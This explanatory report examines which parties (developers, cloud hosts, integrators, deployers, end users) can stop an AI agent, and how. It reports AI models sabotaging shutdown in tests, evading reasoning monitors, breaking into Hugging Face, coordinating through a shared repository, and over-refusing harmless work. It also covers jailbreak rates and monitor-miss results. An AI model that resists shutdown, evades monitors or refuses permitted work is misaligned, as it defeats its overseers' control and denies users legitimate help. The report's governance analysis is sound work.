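# Who Can Stop an AI System: Veto Power Among Developers, Integrators, Deployers and End Users

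## The parties in an AI supply chain and what it takes to stop a system

A veto over an AI system is the power to prevent or halt what it does, whether by refusing a request, blocking an action, pausing the work, cutting off access or withdrawing the system. Most AI products pass through several companies before reaching the end user. Each company, like the end user, can stop some part of the product, but few of them can stop all of it. This matters most with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, using tools such as email accounts, databases and payment services. A payment that an agent has already sent is harder to deal with than a chatbot's bad answer, which a person can ignore.

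### One refund agent and the companies behind it

In a typical arrangement, a hypothetical shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A *developer* trained the model the agent runs on. A cloud company, the *host*, runs the model and the agent's program on its servers. The program came from an *integrator*, a software firm that built the model into a product by adding instructions, the shop's returns policy, and links to the order database and a payment service. The integrator may have started from an *agent platform*, ready-made software for building agents, giving them permissions and running them. The shop is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to work under its own authority. A clerk at the returns desk is the *end user*, who tells the agent which case to look at. The payment company that moves the money and the customer seeking the refund are outside the product.

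Other chains are longer or shorter. A *fine-tuner* might train the model further on the shop's old refund cases. A shop that chose a model with *open weights*, parameters that anyone can download, could run everything on its own machines without the developer or a cloud company. One firm can also fill several roles. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a scheduling assistant for which OpenAI trained the model, ran it and connected it to tools, while an outside firm wrote the instructions and the interface.

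The terms for these parties aren't settled, which causes confusion when people compare documents. Shavit and colleagues use "system deployer" for whoever builds and operates the product, so the term covers the integrator and part of what the host does. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the firm in the middle the "deployer" and the shop the "user". The EU's AI Act assigns the same companies its own set of legal roles.

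Knowledge of the system is divided among the parties, whatever they are called. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their model's limits and the known ways it fails, but not how customers will use it. The firms in the middle tailor the model to the setting where harm happens, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users understand their own use best but may never hear of faults found further up the chain, sometimes because a supplier keeps them confidential. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so they belong to no single firm. In the shop's case, the developer might know that its model sometimes misreads dates, the integrator might know that the returns policy depends on dates, and the shop might know that a holiday extension has just changed them.

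### How a model's output becomes a refund

On its own, a model only produces output. An ordinary program, which engineers call a harness, has to act on it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for people who build on its models, happens to list refunds among its examples, and its five steps fit the shop closely:

1. The program sends the model the clerk's request, with a list of tools the model may use.
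2. The model returns a *tool call*, a structured message that names a tool, such as one for submitting refunds, and supplies any inputs it needs.
3. The program runs the matching code.
4. The program sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a final reply or returns another tool call, and the cycle repeats.

At the third step, the program presents a *credential* (a password, key or token that lets it use the shop's account), and the payment service carries out the refund. The model never has direct access to the account. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a model's reply as "a request, not a decision".

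Most stops take effect after the model requests an action and before the program executes it. The legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the program is conventional software, so someone can halt it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. Telling the model to stop is a weaker measure. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The tests were stylised, so they show that this behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

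An integrator can also use the gap to make some errors impossible. OpenAI advises builders not to let the model fill in facts that the program already has. If the clerk has opened an order on screen, the program can supply the order number, so the model decides only whether to submit the refund. This prevents the model from refunding the wrong order, though it can still approve a refund it shouldn't.

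Some tool calls run without first passing through the integrator's program. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and a sandbox for running code, on its own servers. The work is usually complete before the integrator's program sees any record of it. An integrator can leave such a tool switched off, but once it is on, the program generally cannot inspect and deny individual calls.

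*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses the term "commit point" for the point after which a tool cannot undo its action on its own. The paper found that pausing or cancelling a run in popular agent software did not reliably stop actions already under way.

### Five kinds of stop

People use "stop the AI" to mean different things. The narrowest is *refusing a request*, where the clerk types an instruction and either the model declines it or a filter in front of the model blocks it. A refusal does not undo earlier refunds, and it can create new problems. On Anthropic's interface, for example, a refusal ends the cycle of tool calls, and the integrator's program has to handle whatever the agent left half done.

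*Denying one action* happens later in the path, after the model has issued a tool call. If the call is for a £900 refund, for example, the program's rules, a supervisor with an approval button or the payment company can reject it while the rest of the work continues. Human approval is the standard version of this. Its weakness, which Shavit and colleagues noted early, is that someone who must approve many actions has to approve each one quickly and so gives it less thought.

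*Pausing a run* stops the whole task but allows it to be resumed later. The difficulty is that the task may be left partly done. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent arranging a meeting for five people, halted after it has sent two invitations. They suggest that an agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that would tell the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. In the shop, the equivalent is a customer who has an email promising a refund that the agent never submitted.

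*Revoking access* removes an account or a credential. If the shop cancels the payment key, the agent can still look up orders and answer questions, but it can't pay anyone. Shavit and colleagues treat this separately from ending the agent because it is a much smaller intervention. The same kind of stop has a much larger effect further up the chain. If the developer closes the integrator's account, every shop that bought the product loses its refund agent at once.

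*Withdrawing* a model or product takes it away from everyone, except those using copies the company doesn't control. Perez recounts that in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users because the US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them and it could not sort users by nationality.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, makes similar distinctions. It would require large developers to maintain separate capabilities for stopping a model from producing output, terminating access, suspending an identified pattern of use and shutting a system down. The distinctions matter because a broader stop interrupts more legitimate activity. Halting something that should have continued is a *wrongful stop*. If a shop shuts down its whole refund agent over one bad payment, every customer in the queue experiences a small wrongful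 stop.

### The four conditions of an effective veto

Many parties hold a formal veto, but a veto is effective only if its holder has the technical means to stop the system, the authority to do so, the knowledge that something is wrong, and enough time to act before the harm happens. The refund agent example shows why all four are necessary. Suppose that on a Saturday evening the agent misreads the holiday extension and starts refunding purchases that are years too old to qualify.

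The clerk notices the problem within minutes and has the authority to act, because the shop's rules let any employee halt a faulty system. But the clerk lacks the means. The clerk's screen has no stop control, and closing the window doesn't stop the program, which runs on the host's server and continues through its queue.

The integrator's on-call engineer could disable the payment key with a single command, and knows about the problem because the clerk has phoned. But under the contract, only the shop's finance manager may cut off payments, and the manager isn't answering. Perez gives a starker example, in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. Still, not everyone should be able to stop everything. Perez also reports a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative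 privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop requires someone entitled to order it and a way to check that the order came from that person.

The developer could shut off the integrator's account in moments, and its terms allow this, but it lacks the knowledge to tell when it should. Refunds from a refund agent look like normal business, each one is small and correctly formatted, and the developer has never seen the shop's returns policy. A fault that appears only across many actions is especially hard to catch from a distance. In one of Perez's scenarios, an assistant drifts away from its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify a halt on its own.

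Finally, the finance manager has the key, the right to cancel it and an automatic alert describing the problem, but the alert arrives after the payments have gone. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Time is probably the easiest of the four conditions to change by design. If the payment service held large refunds for a day, the same alert would give the manager an effective veto.

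A party that meets all four conditions can still fail to act. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, and he later died. Perez uses the case to show that even the simplest stop mechanism depends on someone's willingness to use it. A company that profits from a system may also not want it interrupted.

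The four conditions are adapted from a framework by Perez that has four dimensions. *Technical affordances* are what can be interrupted, where, by whom, how fast and with what side effects. *Interruption authority* is who may order a stop. *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence that justifies a stop, and *epistemic standing* is whose knowledge counts in the decision. The first two become means and authority, almost unchanged. Perez treats time as one aspect of the technical side, but here it is a separate condition because an agent can finish before anyone can use a working switch. Triggers and standing mostly become part of knowledge, which blurs the difference between knowing something and being believed. A clerk who is right about the refunds but whom nobody is obliged to believe has knowledge without standing, and in practice that looks like a lack of authority. Perez's dimensions are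 for judging a whole legal regime, while the four conditions are for testing one party at one moment.

Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering liability. They draw on Fraser and Suzor, who argue that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. On that Saturday evening, the clerk has the knowledge and the developer has the control.

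### Six places to halt a running agent

A party's means of stopping a system also depend on which parts of it the party can reach. Perez, whose study of about 1,200 AI incidents found no stop in roughly four-fifths of them, identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent, but a stop at any one of them leaves something running.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What survives a stop there |
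|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Tool calls that the model has already issued may still go through |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry, switch to another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud host | Someone can restart the program elsewhere; the model stays available to its other customers |
| The model's servers | Developer, or the host where a cloud company runs the model | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
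| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere; the cut may also damage the logs |

The host appears in two of these rows and could stop the refund agent by itself, yet it knows less about refunds than anyone else in the chain. The shop controls the link to the payment service, the row that matters most on Saturday evening, but no party controls every row. None of the six stops reverses what the agent has already done outside its own program, including the payments it has placed, the emails it has sent and the order records it has changed.

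Perez states that the numbering of the six sites is not a shutdown sequence and that the list is incomplete. In a July 2026 test, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated through a shared repository of software components, a channel that is not on the list.

The order of intervention still matters. A sensible sequence for the shop would be to cancel the payment key first, so that no new money leaves, then halt the program with its logs intact, and then work through the pending refunds. Cutting the server's power first could destroy the only record of which customers the agent had paid.

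Any one party may be asleep, unwilling or locked out, so Shavit and colleagues proposed that both the system deployer and the data centre operator should be able to shut down a user's agent. Both would need to know roughly what each agent on their machines is doing. The data centre operator would then be monitoring the shop's refunds and its customers' data, a privacy problem that the white paper acknowledges but does not resolve.

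## What a model developer can refuse or shut off

A developer can stop more than anyone else because every product built on its model depends on the developer to keep the model available. Its controls differ mainly in how much they stop at once. A refusal trained into the model affects a single request. Classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity, can block a request, send it to a different model or halt a whole task. Suspending an account stops everything one customer has built on the developer's models, and withdrawing a model affects everyone who uses it.

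| Control | What triggers it | How fast it acts | Harmless use it interrupts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | A request of a kind the model has learned to decline | Within the reply | Usually one request | Tool calls from earlier steps |
| Classifier | Signs of misuse or of unauthorised behaviour by the model | Seconds, or longer if it calls in a slower check | Whole fields of work, if the developer sets it too broadly | Tool calls that have already left for the integrator's program |
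| Account suspension | A breach of terms, suspicious use or a business decision | Moments after the decision, which may come days after the conduct | Every end user of that customer's products | Actions under way, and anything the customer runs on another model |
| Withdrawal | A serious fault in the model, or a government order | Hours to days | Everyone who uses the model | Copies outside the developer's control, and actions under way |

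### Whose instructions outrank whose

A model can receive conflicting instructions from several parties, so developers publish a ranking of whose instructions take priority and train the model to follow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, combines fixed rules with defaults that others may change. According to UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, the December 2025 edition ranks instructions from root at the top through system and developer to user. In this ranking, "developer" means a firm that builds on OpenAI's model, such as the integrator of the refund agent.

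Neither the integrator nor the end user can override root and system rules. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, a hard rule forbids the model from helping a user make a bomb, and nothing the integrator has written changes that. The document also says the model should generally insult a user who asks to be roasted, because the policy against abuse is only a default and the user's request overrides it.

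Anthropic ranks three parties, which its *Claude's new constitution* calls "principals": Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its model, and the users. The integrator is an operator. Under *Claude's Constitution*, operators can unlock some behaviour that is off by default, such as depicting violence in fiction, and they can confine the model to their own line of business. They can also let users change the model's behaviour, though only as far as operators can themselves, or prevent users from changing it at all. Even with permission to write violent fiction, a model should hold back if the user appears to be a child.

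Suppose the integrator has told the refund agent never to submit a refund above £200 and never to explain the limit. The clerk asks for a £900 refund, and for the reason if it is refused. Under the Model Spec, the agent first looks for a root or system rule that settles the matter. There isn't one, so the integrator's instruction outranks the clerk's, and the agent should decline without explaining the limit. Typing "I'm the manager" doesn't change this, because it is still a user's message.

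Anthropic's constitution leads to the same refusal for a slightly different reason. The model should follow an operator's restriction if a legitimate business could plausibly want it, and a cap on refunds easily meets that test. But some protections for users hold whatever the operator says. The model should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and it shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. An operator also may not turn the model against the users it serves. The agent should therefore tell the clerk that it won't make the refund, and the clerk can then ring the finance manager. The constitution would not allow the agent to pretend that the refund had gone through, even if the integrator had told it to. In the Model Spec, the clerk's protection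 depends more on rank, because an integrator can change a default but not a rule that OpenAI has placed above the integrator's level.

Both documents describe the companies' training goals. Anthropic concedes that the model's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", so the rankings are closer to a staff handbook than to access permissions, which a program enforces.

### How often trained refusals go wrong

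A model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports on the first kind of failure in its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September. The company tested Astra with cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model itself, before any other safeguard applied.

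Jailbreak resistance doesn't always improve from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found it had slipped in GPT-6.2, its November model, and had to adjust the model's refusal boundaries, which only partly fixed the problem.

Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, cover both wrongly refusing harmless requests and failing to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, from June 2026, refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 still handled harmful requests well and wrongly refused about as rarely as any recent model. Mythos 5.1, in September, rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave bad answers to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often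 than other recent Claude models.

A developer can reduce both unsafe answers and refusals of safe requests, although Sonnet 5 might suggest that reducing one increases the other. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card for the model of the same name, interprets the results as showing that the model refused more unsafe requests and answered more safe ones.

How safely a model responds also depends on the instructions it is given. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's own chat site, where the product adds safety instructions. An integrator that builds directly on the model and writes its own instructions may not get that benefit.

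All these tests use requests that would be dangerous in almost any setting. The refund agent's Saturday evening mistake began with an ordinary request, so a developer could improve every figure above without preventing any wrong refunds.

### Classifiers that block, reroute or halt

With classifiers, a developer can change which requests it blocks without retraining the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, were the same model with different safeguards. According to Perez, Mythos went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies with some safeguards lifted. Fable went to the public, with classifiers that sent requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Rerouting restricts users less than refusing does, because they still get an answer, though not from the model they chose.

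Claude Fable 5's safeguards still caught a lot of ordinary work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable fell back to a weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful work, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. The size of the cut suggests the company had come to see most of the earlier blocks as mistakes.

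Anthropic has also tried to make finer distinctions between the uses it allows and those it blocks. Opus 5 may look for security flaws in source code, which helps defenders, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, a technique more common among attackers. Developers can also set different limits for different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a strongly protected version available to everyone and another that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use. OpenAI has a model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

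Those classifiers are meant to catch misuse by people, so for Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself. It checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour and automatically halts the task if it finds any. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users may be able to review the action before continuing. In a product that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, as the refund agent would, the task stops without that option. The integrator then has to find out which refunds went through.

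OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If each step independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering one, a 500-step task would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>), compared with about 1% for a ten-step task.

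Missed alarms are harder to count, because nobody sees them in normal use. Anthropic ran an earlier monitor, for Claude Opus 4.6, ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Half the attacks escaped in all ten runs and only eight were caught in all ten, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly in tests where researchers had told them to try. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this than its predecessor in some tests.

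A developer can train the model to accept being stopped. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automatic reviewer denied an agent's action, and the agent could then give up, find a safer way, retry, or exploit a badly configured system to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round it. In another test, agents faced very hard hacking exercises, with the surrounding security systems left as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. These are good results, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes such results harder to trust.

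### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Some alerts are ambiguous, and somebody has to decide what happens while staff look into them. OpenAI adopted a rule for this after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) that it generates.
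2. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Unless those teams can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

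Because of the last step, responders need a reason to continue an expensive run rather than a reason to halt it. If they can't agree or can't find the right expert, the run pauses.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI that agents were using an improvised message board to move through its network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI began stopping the runs behind the intrusion only on 19 July, according to the timeline in its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

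The rule alone may not have changed the June decision. A rule for doubtful cases does little when people are confident in a wrong conclusion, as the staff on call seem to have been. "Conclusively" sets a higher standard than they probably applied, but they would still have been judging the alert themselves. An internal team had seen the message board a month earlier, and the leaders handling the July response didn't know about it. The better monitoring may therefore matter more than the deadline. OpenAI told Axios that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

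The rule covers OpenAI's own training runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In August, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all of its own use of Astra with tools. For customers, OpenAI uses the automatic monitor instead. The closer monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

Even if everything works, about an hour can pass between the first signal and the pause. Though quick compared with an intrusion lasting days, that is very slow for an agent that can issue a refund every few seconds. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems, which would remove the delay but also the person who might have recognised a false alarm.

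### Suspending an account

Suspension applies to a customer rather than to a single request or run. It suits misuse that no single request reveals, such as a series of innocent-looking questions that together amount to an attack. OpenAI filters use in real time and also reviews it afterwards. A suspension takes effect almost instantly once someone orders it, but one that follows a review can come well after the damage.

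Suspending the integrator of the refund agent would also cut off shops that did nothing wrong. The integrator's program would keep running with its key to the payment service, and any refund it had just submitted would go through. But it would have no model to determine its next step, such as sending the customer an explanation. Any integrator, careful or malicious, can switch to another developer's model.

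### Safety veto or commercial weapon

A developer with a safety veto over its customers can also use it to hurt competitors. Critics raise this objection, and there are cases to test it against.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Kaplan also pointed to a shortage of computing capacity. Neither reason was about safety. Windsurf's users had to supply their own Anthropic keys, get Claude through another route or change models.

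Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products, and that it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI answered that evaluating rivals' models was normal industry practice.

Safety and competition were harder to separate in June 2026, when Anthropic introduced limits in Fable 5 on requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building systems for training them. Customers wouldn't see these limits, and the model would still answer but be less effective at that work. According to the original text, which a reader quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, the company's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the new safeguard would enforce the ban.

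Anthropic answers the objection by arguing that such help can itself be dangerous. In a passage that Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes and criticises, the company worries about speeding up other developers who build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It expected to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to an estimate quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

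That figure addresses complaints about ordinary customers losing service, but it is a much weaker response to a rival's complaint, since a measure aimed at competitors would affect few organisations anyway. Anthropic could also use its own models to develop their successors, so the restriction fell on others. The secrecy made this worse, because a customer who receives deliberately weaker help can't contest it or tell it apart from an ordinary bad answer.

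Anthropic gave way on the secrecy but kept the restriction. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and that customers using its programming interface would receive a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) recorded the change in a correction dated 11 June, two days after the release.

The objection is right that developers can use this power for commercial ends. Windsurf lost its access for business reasons, through the same kind of control a developer would use against a criminal. The case gives less support to the claim that safety is usually a pretext, since Anthropic didn't pretend that Windsurf was dangerous. Cases are harder to judge when the developer's stated risk and its commercial interest both favor a cutoff. An outsider can then at least ask whether the developer discloses the cutoff and applies the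 same rule to customers who aren't competitors. Governments have a similar worry. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about whether a supplier's limits should bind the military.

### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model is the broadest way a developer can stop it, and the disruption depends on what the developer can replace it with. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, traces the fault to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users got the previous version back, so few lost a working product. The post also argues that the restored model continued to do harm. Any rollback carries this risk, and people may assume the older version is safe because it is familiar.

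Developers sometimes withdraw a model even when it doesn't suit them. OpenAI took down an unreleased model that its staff were using so that it could test the model further. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an employee who called the system "well loved" and said the decision hurt the company's own research. However, the model was an internal tool, so there were no paying customers to complain.

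A company can also end up withdrawing more than it needs to. In June 2026, Anthropic pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to an order that covered only foreign nationals, but US citizens lost access too because the company had no narrower control. Access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. A developer that wants to avoid this problem has to build narrower controls beforehand.

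Even withdrawing a model completely doesn't stop an integrator's program, which may switch to a substitute within seconds if someone has set one up.

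## Cloud-hosted models, fine-tuned versions and downloadable weights

A developer has its full set of controls only while the model runs on the developer's servers. Many customers instead rent the model through a cloud company, train their own version, install it on a closed network or download it. The further the model moves from the developer's servers, the less the developer can see of how people use it and the harder it becomes to cut off anyone's access.

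| Arrangement | Who sees the traffic | Who can suspend a customer | Who can withdraw the model | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API (programming interface) | Developer | Developer, sometimes down to one end user | Developer | Developer |
| Model sold through a cloud company | Cloud company, developer or both, depending on the model | Cloud company, and often the developer under its own terms | Either, sometimes on different dates | Developer, by supplying new versions |
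| Fine-tuning through an API | Whoever hosts the fine-tuned version | The host | The host, usually when it retires the base model | Customer, through its training data |
| Copy in the customer's isolated environment | Customer | Customer, over its own staff | Customer | Developer, if the customer approves |
| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, unless the user rents the model from a host | Nobody, once people have copies | Anyone with a copy |

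### Blocking one user or a whole company

A developer can block access quite narrowly on its own service. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An integrator whose product repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the integrator's access to the model.

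An integrator can limit the damage by attaching a code to each request that distinguishes one end user from another without naming them. OpenAI can then block the person responsible without cutting off any shop's refund agent. The codes are optional, though, and OpenAI can't currently unblock one, even if it was blocked by mistake. A blocked person can also come back under a new account unless the integrator prevents it.

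Google has similar escalating measures for customers who use its Gemini models directly. Its *Abuse monitoring* lists an email, temporary limits, temporary suspension and, as a last resort, account closure, which can extend to other Google services.

### Who watches when a cloud company runs the model

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out other companies' models. Their monitoring rules differ, sometimes even between two models on the same cloud.

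Amazon Web Services (AWS) monitors the use of models on Amazon Bedrock. It runs each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer can't access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all prompts and replies for up to 30 days and checks them with automated classifiers. AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag, but AWS doesn't share the retained material with Anthropic. Some customers are exempt until the end of 2026.

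If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer for an explanation. It can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer is breaking the rules or doesn't reply. A shop could therefore lose its refund agent by missing an email sent to the address on its AWS account.

As the seller of Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic also has a contractual right to suspend any customer it reasonably believes is breaking its usage policy. Its terms appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. But AWS holds the traffic that would show a violation, so Anthropic would have to hear about it from AWS, the customer or an outsider.

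In Microsoft Foundry, which company does the monitoring depends on the model. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft does it and doesn't make the prompts available to OpenAI. For Claude, Microsoft supplies the machines, but Anthropic operates the model and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's reviewers. If the integrator of the refund agent swapped an OpenAI model for Claude inside the same Microsoft account, Anthropic could then see the shop's refunds.

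For OpenAI's models, Microsoft looks for patterns as well as single bad prompts. Its system considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer seems to intend it, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. An automated reviewer checks what the system flags, and staff may step in when its confidence is too low. Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. Microsoft may cut off access sooner if the abuse is severe or recurring.

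A customer can't always get a block lifted quickly. According to an AI-written answer posted in May 2026 on Microsoft's help forum (Microsoft, 2026), a startup blocked for "suspicious activity" couldn't clear the restriction itself, so it had to go through support staff.

On Google's cloud, both Google and a model's developer may monitor how customers use the model. Google turned its Vertex AI service into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026 (Dooskin, *Securing the Agentic Era*, 2026). For models that it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google Cloud normally logs every prompt and reply for up to 30 days. Google and the developer both run automated tools over the logs, and anyone using Fable 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic. Google may suspend or end a customer's access to the platform or to its cloud services generally.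 A shop that also keeps its website and order database there could lose access to those as well as its refund agent.

Some customers can opt out of part of this monitoring. For its ordinary models, Google logs only prompts that need investigation after its classifiers flag something, and it exempts customers with a master agreement by default. Microsoft lets customers with a dedicated account team, or in certain programmes, apply for reduced monitoring, but warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. These exemptions protect confidential data, but a cloud company may therefore know least about some of its biggest users.

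A cloud company may also withdraw a model on a different timetable from the developer's. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the notice period for newer models on Bedrock is either six months or 45 days, and AWS's dates may not match the developer's. After the final date, requests fail, and AWS doesn't move customers to a replacement.

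A developer and a cloud company can retire the same model on different dates. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2024 edition of GPT-4o, and the versions customers have fine-tuned from it, on 14 January 2027. Microsoft scheduled fine-tuned versions of the same edition to run until 31 March, eleven weeks later. The gap does little harm in a routine retirement, but it would matter if the developer had found a dangerous fault. The developer would then need the cloud company's cooperation or a contract that lets it require a shutdown. For GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS has agreed to follow OpenAI's schedule, including the exception for safety.

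### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API supplies examples, and the developer or cloud company trains a private version and keeps it on its own servers. The host can still monitor that version, suspend the customer or shut the version down. But the training can weaken the model's refusals, even if the customer doesn't intend this.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. They trained eight chat models on ordinary, harmless datasets and tested the 138 resulting versions with harmful requests. In 84 of them, compliance rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, originally complied with 0.7% of the requests. After the lighter of two kinds of training, nine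 of its fifteen versions complied with between 34% and 59%. These models are much smaller than the ones leading developers sell, so the figures may not apply to Claude or GPT.

General instructions and coding examples weakened refusals in most versions, but medical exam questions didn't, and school maths problems weakened them in only one model. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that the same maths problems substantially weakened safety in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept its refusals after maths training in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Differences in the training or the safety tests may explain the conflict. Chance also plays a part, since repeating the same training on the same data sometimes changed harmful compliance by as much as 26 points. An integrator can't tell from its data alone whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so it has to test the finished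 version.

Cao and colleagues also examined whether fine-tuning had erased the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They built a simple detector from the original model's internal activity and applied it, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version. At the end of the request, the detector still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even in versions that complied with most harmful ones. The separation shrank only at the point just before the answer began, and it shrank more in versions whose refusals had weakened more.

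A host could run a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, like the ones OpenAI runs on its own agents. The monitor might still catch requests that a fine-tuned model no longer refuses, but if the model has been downloaded, only the user could run it.

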